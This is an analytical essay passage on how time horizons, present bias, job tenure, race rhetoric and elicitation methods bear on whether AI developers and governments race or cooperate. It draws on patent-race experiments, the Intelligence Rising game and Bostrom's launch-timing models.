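Theories of patent races predict that firms invest most when they are tied, and that a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. Economists have tested this for more than two decades, with mixed results. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a wider gap did not leave one player racing alone. Tied players invested more near the end, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so the approaching finish may not have been the reason.

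Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found behaviour closer to the theory. Their 94 participants played 470 races, in each of which the players competed to be first to accumulate 16 points of knowledge. In each round, a player could buy zero, one or two points, and both players got an extra point if both invested. In theory, a player two or more points behind should stop investing, and the leader should then slow down.

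| Position at the start of a round | Average points bought, long races | Average points bought, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Laggards eased off but often didn't quit. Their persistence seldom paid, because players who began a race ahead won about 95% of the time.

Laggards may behave differently in the AI race experiment than in patent race experiments because catching up costs them less. A laggard in a patent race pays for every extra point and loses the money if it fails, whereas one in the AI race earns more in each round by choosing Unsafe, and the accumulated risk matters only if it catches up. Which experiment is closer to a real race depends on whether the laggard itself has to pay to speed up. An AI developer that cut safety testing to catch up would save money at first, but one that doubled its computing budget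 would not.

### Longer and shorter races

Every group in the AI race experiment played under the same rule for ending the race, so the experiment cannot show whether a longer horizon makes people race less. Two patent-race experiments varied the horizon, but neither gave players a choice about safety.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, had 86 participants in Zurich play a game in which one member of a pair could pay each round to raise the chance of an advance. The player ahead earned 200 points a round and the player behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 points each when the researchers set competition low and nothing when they set it high. The chance of the game ending after each round was 10% in some sessions and 80% in others.

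Level players invested more when the game was likely to last. In the first round, they chose investments that gave them a chance of an advance about 9 percentage points higher under the long horizon than under the short one. This is probably because a lead earns money for as long as the game continues, which justifies a larger investment. If level players earn nothing and the game is certain to end after one round, the most profitable investment gives a 15% chance of an advance.

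This is the opposite of the common belief about horizons, and it fits the theory that patience makes a lasting lead more valuable. However, the test had only two sessions for each horizon, so chance differences between groups could account for part of the gap. Aghion and colleagues also analysed only first-round choices, because players' positions were random only in that round.

A short horizon discouraged laggards more when competition was fierce. In a fiercely competitive market, a laggard that catches up earns nothing until it pulls ahead, and a game that will soon end leaves little time for that.

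Kassab and Xie instead varied the distance to the finish, starting some races with 16 points to go and others with 8. In theory, the distance should not matter, because effort depends only on the gap between the players. Overall, players bought 1.34 points a round in short races and 1.19 in long ones. The difference came from those who played the short races first, who slowed from 1.30 points in the short races to 1.03 in the long ones. Those who played the long races first bought almost the same number in both, 1.35 in the long races and 1.38 in the short ones. The first group may have slowed because the finish was farther away, or because they had learned that players who fall behind seldom win.

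Cooperation can also break down as the finish approaches. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, let players do their research jointly or compete. In his model, firms that start level cooperate at first, which slows the race. They break their agreement in the last stage if they will compete in the market afterwards, but cooperate to the end if they can collude in that market. If one firm is more than one step ahead, they never cooperate. The results of 86 experimental races broadly supported the model, though the pattern was less clear than the theory predicts. This suggests that whether rivals in a real race keep an agreement may depend on what they expect to happen after someone wins, as well as on how close the prize is.

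### The missing treatment

A direct test of the time horizon would keep the Safe and Unsafe choices from the AI race experiment and change only the chance that the race ends after each round from the fifth on. A maximum risk of 60% would work best, because at that level the length of the race can change which strategy is the better choice. At 10%, a player who always chooses Unsafe does better than one who starts Safe and then copies the opponent, whichever of these strategies the opponent uses. At 90%, the copier does better, even in a short race.

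The next table compares these two strategies at 60%, using the original experiment's payoffs. The last column shows how confident a player must be that the rival also starts with Safe and then copies, rather than always choosing Unsafe, for copying to be the better choice.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Copier against copier | Unsafe against copier | Copier against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Confidence needed |
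|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 56 | 45 | 11 | 25 | 56% |
| 20% (the original) | 9 | 59 | 47 | 17 | 27 | 48% |
| 5% | 24 | 74 | 59 | 47 | 39 | None |

Players who reason this way should therefore choose Safe more often in longer races. Copying becomes the better choice against both strategies once the race lasts more than about 18 rounds on average. The opposite result, like that of Aghion and colleagues, would be strong evidence against the common belief, at least for a race with this kind of prize.

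This treatment would still mix two meanings of "time horizon", the time until the prize and the length of the rivalry. Both increase with the length of the race because the prize arrives when the race ends. To separate them, researchers could award the prize after five rounds in one group and after twenty in another, and have every pair play for thirty rounds. If players in the first group were less safe before the prize, the cause would be the earlier prize, not a shorter relationship. It would also help to assign players to all groups at random and at the same time, so that differences in nationality could not distort the comparison, as they may have with the 10% group.

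### Playing governments and AI companies

*Intelligence Rising*, the role-playing game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, lacks this kind of control but simulates a much richer race. Teams of players run the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams commit to their moves at the same time and can keep some secret. They can spend their research effort on making AI more capable or safer. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe.

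The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. The groups included university classes, think tanks, insurers and staff of AI companies. At least 39 of the games had players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most in-person players were in Europe, and 21 games took place in the United Kingdom.

The companies raced by hiring each other's researchers and focusing on work that would speed up their later research. They often ignored safety until the end or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. Governments usually joined the race by backing their own companies. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

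Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams made one, the facilitator running the game could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Deals made under time pressure in the last stage generally failed. The best results came when governments recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Agreements could also collapse after a simulated US election, especially one that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican. This partly reflects the casting, since even American players found it hard to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

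No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players already knew a great deal about the risks, so ignorance is not a good explanation. But nobody was in real danger, and players who had spent hours racing may have wanted to see how the story ended.

The games are not a controlled test because no comparison group played under different rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They drew on the recollections of three facilitators who had also judged the results of players' moves, and written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games.

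We also can't tell from the games why agreements failed so often near the end. The decisive technology was close by then, which could have tempted teams to race for it, but the session was also nearly over, so a team that cheated had little retaliation to fear, as in the known last round of a repeated game.

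## How do leaders and organisations come to have short or long horizons?

Game theorists usually take a player's patience as given, and experimenters set the length of a rivalry themselves. In practice, a leader's horizon depends on habits of mind, the terms of the job, age and beliefs about the other side, any of which can change while the technology stays the same. In *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, Streich and Levy (2007) complained that political scientists had paid little attention to how people weigh the present against the future and had mostly borrowed the economists' standard model.

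### Planning to cooperate next year

In the standard model, each year of delay shrinks a payoff by the same factor δ, so people never change a plan just because time has passed. Many real people do. Someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, yet prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow. Economists call this present bias and usually model it by adding a second factor, β:

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

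Here u₀ is the payoff now, u₁ the payoff in a year, and so on. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks all later payoffs by the same proportion. If β is 1, this is the standard model.

Suppose Lab A has a δ of 0.55 and a β of 0.75, and faces the payoffs in the first payoff table (5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual racing). Its rival plays grim trigger. This year the two labs agree to cooperate starting next year. Today, A values cooperating from next year at 2.75 and racing from next year at 2.57, so it signs the agreement intending to keep it.

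When next year comes, cooperating is worth 3 now and 2.75 later, or 5.75 in total. Racing is worth 5 now and 0.92 later, or 5.92. A therefore races, although it has learned nothing new about its rival or the technology. It might then make an equally sincere promise to start cooperating the year after.

With these payoffs, A cooperates with a grim-trigger rival only if δ is at least 1/(1 + β). A rival that plays tit for tat is easier to exploit. A can race once and gain 2, lose 3 the next year by letting the rival race back, and then return to cooperation. A keeps cooperating only if 3βδ is at least 2.

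| β | Lowest δ for cooperation with grim trigger | Lowest δ for cooperation with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no present bias) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.938 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | None is high enough |

Streich and Levy concluded that present bias makes cooperation harder than Axelrod had suggested. The table shows that this mostly affects forgiving strategies. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* also found, in theory and in simulations, that present bias undermined tit for tat and similar strategies but made little difference to harsh ones such as grim trigger. This is a problem for rivals who need a forgiving strategy because they sometimes misread each other.

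Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated that the present-bias parameter β is 0.938 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. If a firm's managers care only about revenue, present bias barely raises the threshold. It matters more if they are tempted by the immediate pride of announcing a breakthrough or immediate relief from a hostile press.

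The estimates of β come from experiments on individuals, which usually compare today with a date days or weeks away, whereas the example above treats a whole year as "now". If the gains from racing arrive only after a year or more, β shrinks the reward and the punishment equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Present bias is therefore most plausible as an explanation when holding back causes an immediate loss, such as when a lab has to cancel a product launch that its customers are waiting for.

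Present bias can also prolong restraint. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Explaining this with the standard discounting model would take a discount rate of about 50% a minute. People in charge of a risky superintelligence launch might likewise keep postponing it. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries about it if one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. Present bias favours whatever is easier today, which may be racing if a rival is close behind and waiting if there is no rival.

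Streich and Levy list other departures from the standard model that the β formula leaves out. People discount small payoffs more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses. If leaders do the same, they will discount the modest yearly benefits of cooperation more steeply than the large prize for winning, and the gains from a good agreement more steeply than the losses from being left behind. But they should also discount a shared disaster less steeply, so these habits don't clearly favour racing.

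### Distant goals and near obstacles

According to construal level theory, people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Someone moving house next year may think of the move as a fresh start, but a week beforehand they think about boxes and van hire. So people judge a distant plan mainly by whether its goal is desirable, and a near one by whether it is practical. *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (Krebs and Rapport, 2012) applies this theory to relations between states.

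In a technology race, the theory predicts that governments will struggle to carry out agreements they signed years earlier. Ministers who negotiate a limit on AI training that starts in five years will think mostly about its purpose, which is easy to support, so they will tend to write an ambitious text and leave the details for later. When the limit takes effect, their officials must let foreign inspectors into data centres and tell companies which projects to cancel. Support then falls, even if everyone still thinks the danger is just as great.

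Present bias predicts the same broken promise, but the two explanations call for different remedies. A present-biased government knew what the agreement would demand when it signed, but balks when it has to comply, so it helps to start the agreement at once or to attach an immediate penalty to leaving it. A government that thought only about the goal never worked out what the agreement would demand. It needs to settle the inspection rules and name the sites before signing, even though this makes the agreement harder to reach.

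Six experiments in Halevy and Berson's *Thinking about the distant future promotes the prospects of peace* fit the theory. People thought peace between hostile groups was more likely in the distant future than in the near future. According to Stanford's business school, the average optimism score in one experiment rose from 2.9 to 3.9 when the researchers gave people a later date. In another, people were more hopeful about the conflict in eastern Ukraine when asked about 2030 than about 2020.

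One simpler explanation is that any change seems more likely when there is more time for it. Halevy and Berson designed the other four experiments to rule out such explanations, and in one they asked about full-scale war between the United States and Iran as well as peace. But the experiments measured what people expected to happen, and a minister who thinks peace is likely by 2040 may be no more willing to make a concession for it.

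The theory itself is in doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's main predictions on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, it repeated a well-known study in which people who thought about the distant future thought more abstractly than people who thought about the near future, by 0.92 standard deviations. The new study found a difference of 0.08. With the original figure, a random person from the distant-future group would think more abstractly than one from the near-future group about 74% of the time. With the new one, it would be 52%.

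Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants had been inattentive, that some translations had changed the meaning of the questions, and that the methods for making events seem distant were weak or confusing. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new replication both showed an effect of distance in time. The dispute is about how large the effect is and when it appears. Until researchers settle it, the theory is a reason to check an agreement's practical details early, but a poor basis for predicting that a particular agreement will fail.

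A distant danger can also seem abstract, so a nearer date might help cooperation. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says he thinks people doubt that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence because they assume the danger will always look as abstract as it does today. He argues that if progress is gradual, governments close to the threshold will be able to see what existing systems can do. But he also thinks the first lab to automate AI research could suddenly gain an overwhelming lead, which would increase the pressure to race.

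### Rivals who look different distances ahead

Two rivals can also have different horizons. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that established powers often cooperate with a rising rival because the benefits, such as trade, come now, while the threat it may pose is distant and uncertain. The rising power cooperates because it will be in a stronger position if it can grow for some years without provoking anyone. Cooperation therefore depends on the established power caring more about the near future than the rising power does.

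A short horizon can delay confrontation, contrary to the common belief about horizons. Suppose containing a rising rival would cost an established power 3 today in lost trade and spare it an expected loss of 10 in twenty years. An impatient power with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values that future loss at only 1.2 today, so it keeps trading until the loss is about eleven years away. A more patient power with a factor of 0.97 values it at 5.4 and contains its rival immediately.

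Edelstein examines the rise of Germany after its unification in 1871. Britain traded heavily with Germany and for years treated it as a useful partner. In 1890 Britain gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland in return for concessions in East Africa, and the Germans later built a naval base there. After Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet, Britain no longer saw the threat as distant. It settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904, and within a few years Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships.

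But Britain may have had reasons to cooperate that were unrelated to its horizon. For most of this period its chief rivals were France and Russia, and Germany had no fleet that could threaten it, so a far-sighted government might also have cooperated. Waiting can make sense for a patient state too, if it expects to learn more about its rival's intentions. It is also hard to tell how far ahead past leaders were looking except from what they did, and horizons inferred from behaviour cannot then be used to explain that behaviour.

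Edelstein's kind of cooperation also differs from mutual restraint. A country that leads in a technology may sell its rival the machines to make it, because it profits this year and faces the competition only later. The sale narrows the gap between them and may make the later race tighter. The danger is greatest if the leading country's horizon then lengthens, because once it gives more weight to its future decline, it has a reason to act before it grows weaker.

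### Terms of office and the next funding round

Many leaders think ahead only as far as their jobs last. If a head of government has a yearly discount factor of 0.95, faces a 50% chance each year of losing office, and cares only about what happens before then, they will race, just like the government that expected its rivalry to end at that rate. But they would cooperate if they gave the years after leaving office only about half of one per cent of the weight they give the years before, provided their successor kept the agreement. Short terms are therefore a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly when leaders care about almost nothing beyond their time in office, or when successors are likely to abandon the agreements they inherit.

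Successors who abandon agreements are probably the bigger problem. The United States joined a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 under one president and abandoned it in 2018 under the next. A rival that expects this to happen again will offer less for an American promise, even if the president making it is sincere. Simulated elections sometimes ended agreements in the AI role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, and the facilitators found that teams playing China were generally more consistent in trying to reduce risks. But the difference may reflect the players' ideas about how each country behaves.

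A leader's horizon may also affect which policies get considered. Dvir (2021) argues that people with short horizons screen out options early and so compare fewer and less varied policies than people with long horizons. A president who wants results within a year might never ask officials to study an inspection treaty that would take three years to negotiate, so nobody would compare it with racing.

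Company managers also face deadlines. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 US financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if it cost the company a little value, and 78% would give up some value to make earnings look smoother.

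Pressure from investors does not always make companies race. Research is expensive now and pays off later, so a manager who cuts it to meet this quarter's target slows the company down. Safety work is also likely to suffer, because, like maintenance, it mostly prevents later losses. The pressure can speed up or slow down a race, depending on whether speed brings in money this year. Investors also sometimes tolerate years of losses from a company they expect to dominate its market, which gives its managers a reason to show rapid growth instead of profits. The survey recorded only what executives said they would do, shortly after a series of accounting scandals.

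Funding rounds can put more pressure on safety than earnings targets do. Suppose a start-up will run out of cash in a year, and will be worth 100 if it raises more from investors and nothing if it doesn't. Testing its new model thoroughly would delay the release and leave it a 50% chance of raising the money. Skipping the tests would raise that chance to 80%, but carries a 5% risk of an accident that would bankrupt the company. The company's expected value is 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 if it skips the tests and 50 if it runs them. If it already had the money, its expected value would be 95 if it skipped the tests and 100 if it ran them.

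So the same founders, with the same patience and view of the danger, would test only when they had cash. The calculation also includes only the company's own loss from an accident, because the owners can lose no more than the company is worth. A share offering can relieve the shortage of cash, but it can also expose managers to the earnings pressure that Graham and colleagues describe, unless the founders keep enough votes to ignore it.

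### How many years a decision-maker has left

An AI that could cure most diseases and reverse ageing would be worth far more to someone if it arrived within their lifetime. Bostrom considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine would hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

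Few people face that choice, since they could also wait for the technology to become safer. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Let *m* be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, *n* the risk after a successful one, *p* the initial chance of disaster and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The best delay in years is

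(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

or no delay if this is negative. The next table applies the formula to people with different life expectancies, with a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Years of life left without superintelligence | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Best delay, initial risk 50% | Best delay, initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |
| 40 | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
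| 20 | None | 4.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 | None | 0.3 years | 4.8 years |

If the initial risk is 50%, someone with 60 years left should wait until it has fallen to 13%, while someone with ten years left should accept a 48% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom concludes more generally that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, as should people whose lives are poor or miserable. Binder (2021) had already warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

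A person's patience affects how long they should wait before the launch, separately from their life expectancy, and more patience can shorten or lengthen the wait. With 40 years left to live and an initial risk of 50%, a perfectly patient person should wait 9.4 years. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year should wait 11.3 years, because the centuries of extra life are worth less to them. But if life after the launch would be vastly better as well as longer, the patient person should wait about 9 years and the impatient one less than 4, because each year of waiting postpones the better life.

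These figures are based on valuing a life of 1,400 years 35 times as much as one of 40, which most people probably would not do. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. When he assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, the best delays get longer, though the broad pattern remains.

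In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach, arguing that many people care about generations not yet born and that Bostrom's calculations leave out these preferences. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also wants developers to get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Häggström was 58 when he wrote this, so by Bostrom's reckoning he had more to gain from haste than most people.

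Bostrom accepts that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a later launch than self-interest would suggest, but he replies that young people also have parents and grandparents they want to save, so such concerns may roughly cancel out. This reply addresses concern for family better than concern for future generations, whom he deliberately left out. He also warns that his models do not by themselves support any policy, because nobody controls the launch date and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

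The argument matters for the choice between racing and cooperating because it implies that the heads of rival labs or states, one aged 40 and the other 75, can disagree about the pace even if they share the same forecast, estimate of the danger and discount rate. But the calculation only describes what a self-interested person would want, and is not evidence that any leader has hurried for this reason. Leaders may have other motives for speed. Häggström thinks that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is probably driven more by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives.

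Bostrom's advice on timing would also be hard for rivals to follow. He recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers will learn fastest once they can study the real system. A developer with a clear lead could use up that lead by pausing. Two developers who were level would have to race to AGI and then agree to stop just when the temptation to break the agreement was greatest. He suggests that the United States and China might then suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

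### Talk that makes rivals expect a race

People also form expectations from what their rivals say. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that hears a rival's leaders promise to win will expect that rival to speed up, and may speed up itself, which would confirm the rival's own fears.

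In a stag hunt, this can happen without any change in the technology or the payoffs. With a temptation payoff of 2, each lab should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. If both labs put that chance at 60%, both hold back. If a few speeches then lower their estimates to 40%, both race, as each thought the other probably would.

Hostile talk should do less harm to cooperation between rivals with long horizons. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an effective discount factor of 0.6, a lab needs to be at least 50% confident that its rival will play grim trigger, so speeches that lower its confidence below that would end cooperation. With a factor of 0.855, it needs to be only 9% confident, so it would keep cooperating after a good deal of hostile talk.

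Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that the case for racing to AGI depends heavily on this expectation, since one of its four main assumptions is that some rival is already racing or soon will be. They quote many statements that could encourage a rival to think the same. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2025 the American government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan, and OpenAI argued that some copyright rules would hurt the country's chances against China.

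Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be the right response to an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side's conduct affects the other's. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had started. They defined a race as a situation in which a country's main motive for its decisions about advanced AI is to reach AGI first.

Race talk may, however, result from a rivalry rather than cause it. Officials who already want to race have an incentive to say that the other side is ahead, since this helps them win money from their legislature. Rivals who understand this may ignore much of what they hear. It is hard to tell how much difference the talk makes, because no one can observe the same two countries with and without it.

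In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and the Soviet Union was rapidly building its own force.

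## How can someone's discounting and expectations be measured?

A lab may race because it is impatient, because it expects the decisive technology soon, or because it fears cheating that it could not detect in time. Its conduct alone does not show which reason applies, so researchers have to measure patience and beliefs separately. Elicitation is economists' term for getting people to reveal them through questions, choices or rewarded forecasts.

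### Price lists and token budgets

Researchers usually measure patience with a price list. They offer a manager £100 in one month or a larger sum in thirteen months, and raise the larger sum from row to row. Suppose the manager chooses £100 over £115 but chooses £120 over £100. Someone indifferent between £100 and £115 a year later would have a yearly discount factor of 100/115 = 0.87 and a discount rate of 15%. For £120, the figures would be 0.83 and 20%, so the manager's rate lies between 15% and 20%.

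For other delays, the yearly factor is the sooner sum divided by the later one, raised to the power 1/*k*, where *k* is the delay in years. Over short delays, small differences between the sums imply high yearly rates. Someone who is indifferent between $19 today and $20 in 35 days has a yearly factor of 0.59, or a rate of 71%. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) note in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* that laboratory estimates above 100% a year are common. A person with a rate of 5% would give up only about nine cents of the $20 to have it 35 days earlier, so a list with rows a dollar apart is too coarse to distinguish that person from someone with a rate of 10%.

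Choices on price lists also depend on things other than impatience. For example, most people get less satisfaction from a second £100 than from the first. If the manager's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, a switch at £120 implies a factor of √(100/120) = 0.91 and a rate of about 10%, half the original figure. In a Danish study that Andreoni and Sprenger cite, the estimated rate fell from 25% to 10% once the researchers allowed for this effect, which they measured with a separate set of gambles.

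Distrust has a similar effect. If the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the later payment will never come, £120 is worth only £108 on average, and the true rate is 8%. To reduce such doubts, Andreoni and Sprenger sent every payment, early or late, by cheque to the students' campus mailboxes. They had the students address the envelopes themselves and gave them a professor's business card with a promise to deliver any missing payment in person. In a survey, 97% of the students said they trusted that the money would come. Andreoni and Sprenger also warn, in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), that risk the experimenter does not control can look like present bias. In a race, the doubt that matters is instead about whether the rivalry will last.

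Access to credit also complicates measurement. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, point out that choices between sooner and later money measure the return people require on money, which researchers must translate into a discount factor. A manager who can borrow and save at 8% should choose the later payment whenever it returns more than 8%, however patient or impatient, so the choices reflect the bank's rate rather than the manager's patience.

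Andreoni and Sprenger's own method, the convex time budget, measures patience and curvature together. Each of 97 students made 45 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date. A token might be worth 16 cents on the earlier date and 20 cents on the later one, and the researchers paid out one decision at random. A student with no curvature puts every token on whichever date is better value, while a student with curvature spreads them. Leaving aside present bias and everyday spending, the best split is

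sooner payment / later payment = [δᵏ(1 + *r*)]^(−1/(1 − α)),

where δ is the yearly factor, *k* the delay in years, *r* the extra return for waiting, and α the curvature, which is 1 for someone who has none. The estimate of α was 0.92, so the exponent is −12.5. A student with that curvature and a yearly rate of 30%, facing a 70-day delay, would split the money about evenly when waiting pays 5% more. The sooner payment would be half the later one when waiting pays 11%, and a ninth of it when waiting pays 25%. The researcher works backwards from splits like these to the two unknowns.

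The students' average discount rate was 25% to 35% a year, lower than in most earlier experiments but still far above what a bank would charge most firms. More than a third of them never split their tokens, as people with no curvature in their utility would. *On Measuring Time Preferences* (2013) compared convex budgets with a pair of price lists, one for time and one for risk. Both methods fitted the choices used for estimation equally well, but the budgets predicted other choices better.

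Neither experiment involved waiting for more than a few months. In *How to measure time preferences*, Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues asked about money and air quality at delays of up to 50 years, which is closer to what a government weighs in a technology race. They found that the size and order of the options on a list shifted people's apparent discount rates. Asking people to name a later sum they would value as much as the earlier one avoids this problem, but people found that question harder, and their answers were worse at predicting real behaviour such as smoking. Studies that the paper reviews found that laboratory measures of patience also predict credit-card debt and exercise, so these measures are useful despite their flaws.

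### Surveys and hurdle rates

Such experiments are too slow for a large survey, so *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) used a shorter module to cover 80,000 people in 76 countries. It has five hypothetical choices between money today and more money in a year, with each offer based on the previous answer. Another question asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are to give something up today to benefit more later. The module takes a minute or two and is good for ranking people or countries by patience. But the rating has no units, so it cannot serve as the discount factor in the grim-trigger condition, and a minister's answers about household money may have little to do with how the ministry weighs the next decade.

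For companies, an obvious substitute for a measured discount rate is the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which a firm will approve an investment. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, found that large American firms required an average of 12.2% a year after inflation. Taken at face value, that rate implies a yearly discount factor of 0.89.

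But a patient firm may set a high hurdle rate because its projects often fail. If a firm discounts at 2% and a project has a 10% chance of failing each year, the firm needs a return of 1.02/0.9 − 1, or about 13%, in the years when the project survives. Combining that hurdle rate with a separate estimate of the chance that the rivalry will end could therefore count the same risk twice. Companies also waive their hurdle rates for projects they consider strategic, which probably include races for decisive technologies.

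### Why an honest forecast pays

Researchers can reward honest reports of beliefs about dates and rivals more easily than honest reports of patience, because they can eventually check forecasts against events. A scoring rule sets a payment or penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they really think.

The Brier score is the best-known proper rule. The forecaster reports a probability *q*, and the penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. For someone whose true belief is *p*, the expected penalty is

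*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Suppose a lab director thinks there is a 25% chance that a rival will release a more capable model within a year. The next table compares the Brier score with a rule whose penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome.

| Director's report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty under the distance rule |
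|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 25% (honest) | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The distance rule sounds fair, but it would lead the director to report 0%. Anyone who pays forecasters should therefore check the arithmetic first.

Even a proper scoring rule can't make up for a badly worded question. Two people who agree about the technology can give different dates for "AGI" because they mean different things by it. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the framing of a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. It is safer to describe an observable event, ask for its probability by several dates, and then ask for the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. If the answers conflict, the interviewer can point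 this out and let the respondent resolve it.

### Why people still shade their answers

Under the original Brier payments, cautious people had a reason to report a probability nearer 50% than they believed, because it made their pay less variable. Economists fixed this by paying in chances to win a prize instead of in money. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the improved rule where they knew the right answer. They told students the chance that a red urn had been chosen over a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them for that chance. A student who reported *q* had a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue.

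A student who knows that the chance is 80% wins 84% of the time by reporting 80%, 83% by reporting 70%, and 80% by reporting 60%. With an $8 prize, reporting 70% instead of 80% therefore lowers the student's expected winnings by eight cents. It also raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue, the unlikely case, from 36% to 51%, and many students seem to have found this attractive.

When the screen showed these chances, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when the researchers said only that honesty gave the best chance of winning. For odds other than even, the figures were 53% and 20%, and more than half of the false reports from students shown the chances lay between the true figure and one half. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning cut false reports to 32.5%. Another group of students began without the details and learned them through feedback, and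 their false reports rose from 22% to 34% over ten rounds. A *Replication Report* on the study confirmed the pull towards one half.

This bias could reverse a prediction about a race. Suppose a director discounts at 5% a year and believes there is a 75% chance that the decisive technology will arrive within two years and end the rivalry. That amounts to a 50% chance each year, so the effective yearly discount factor is 0.475, too low for cooperation under the first payoff table. If the director reports only 65%, the calculated factor is 0.56, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that cooperation was possible.

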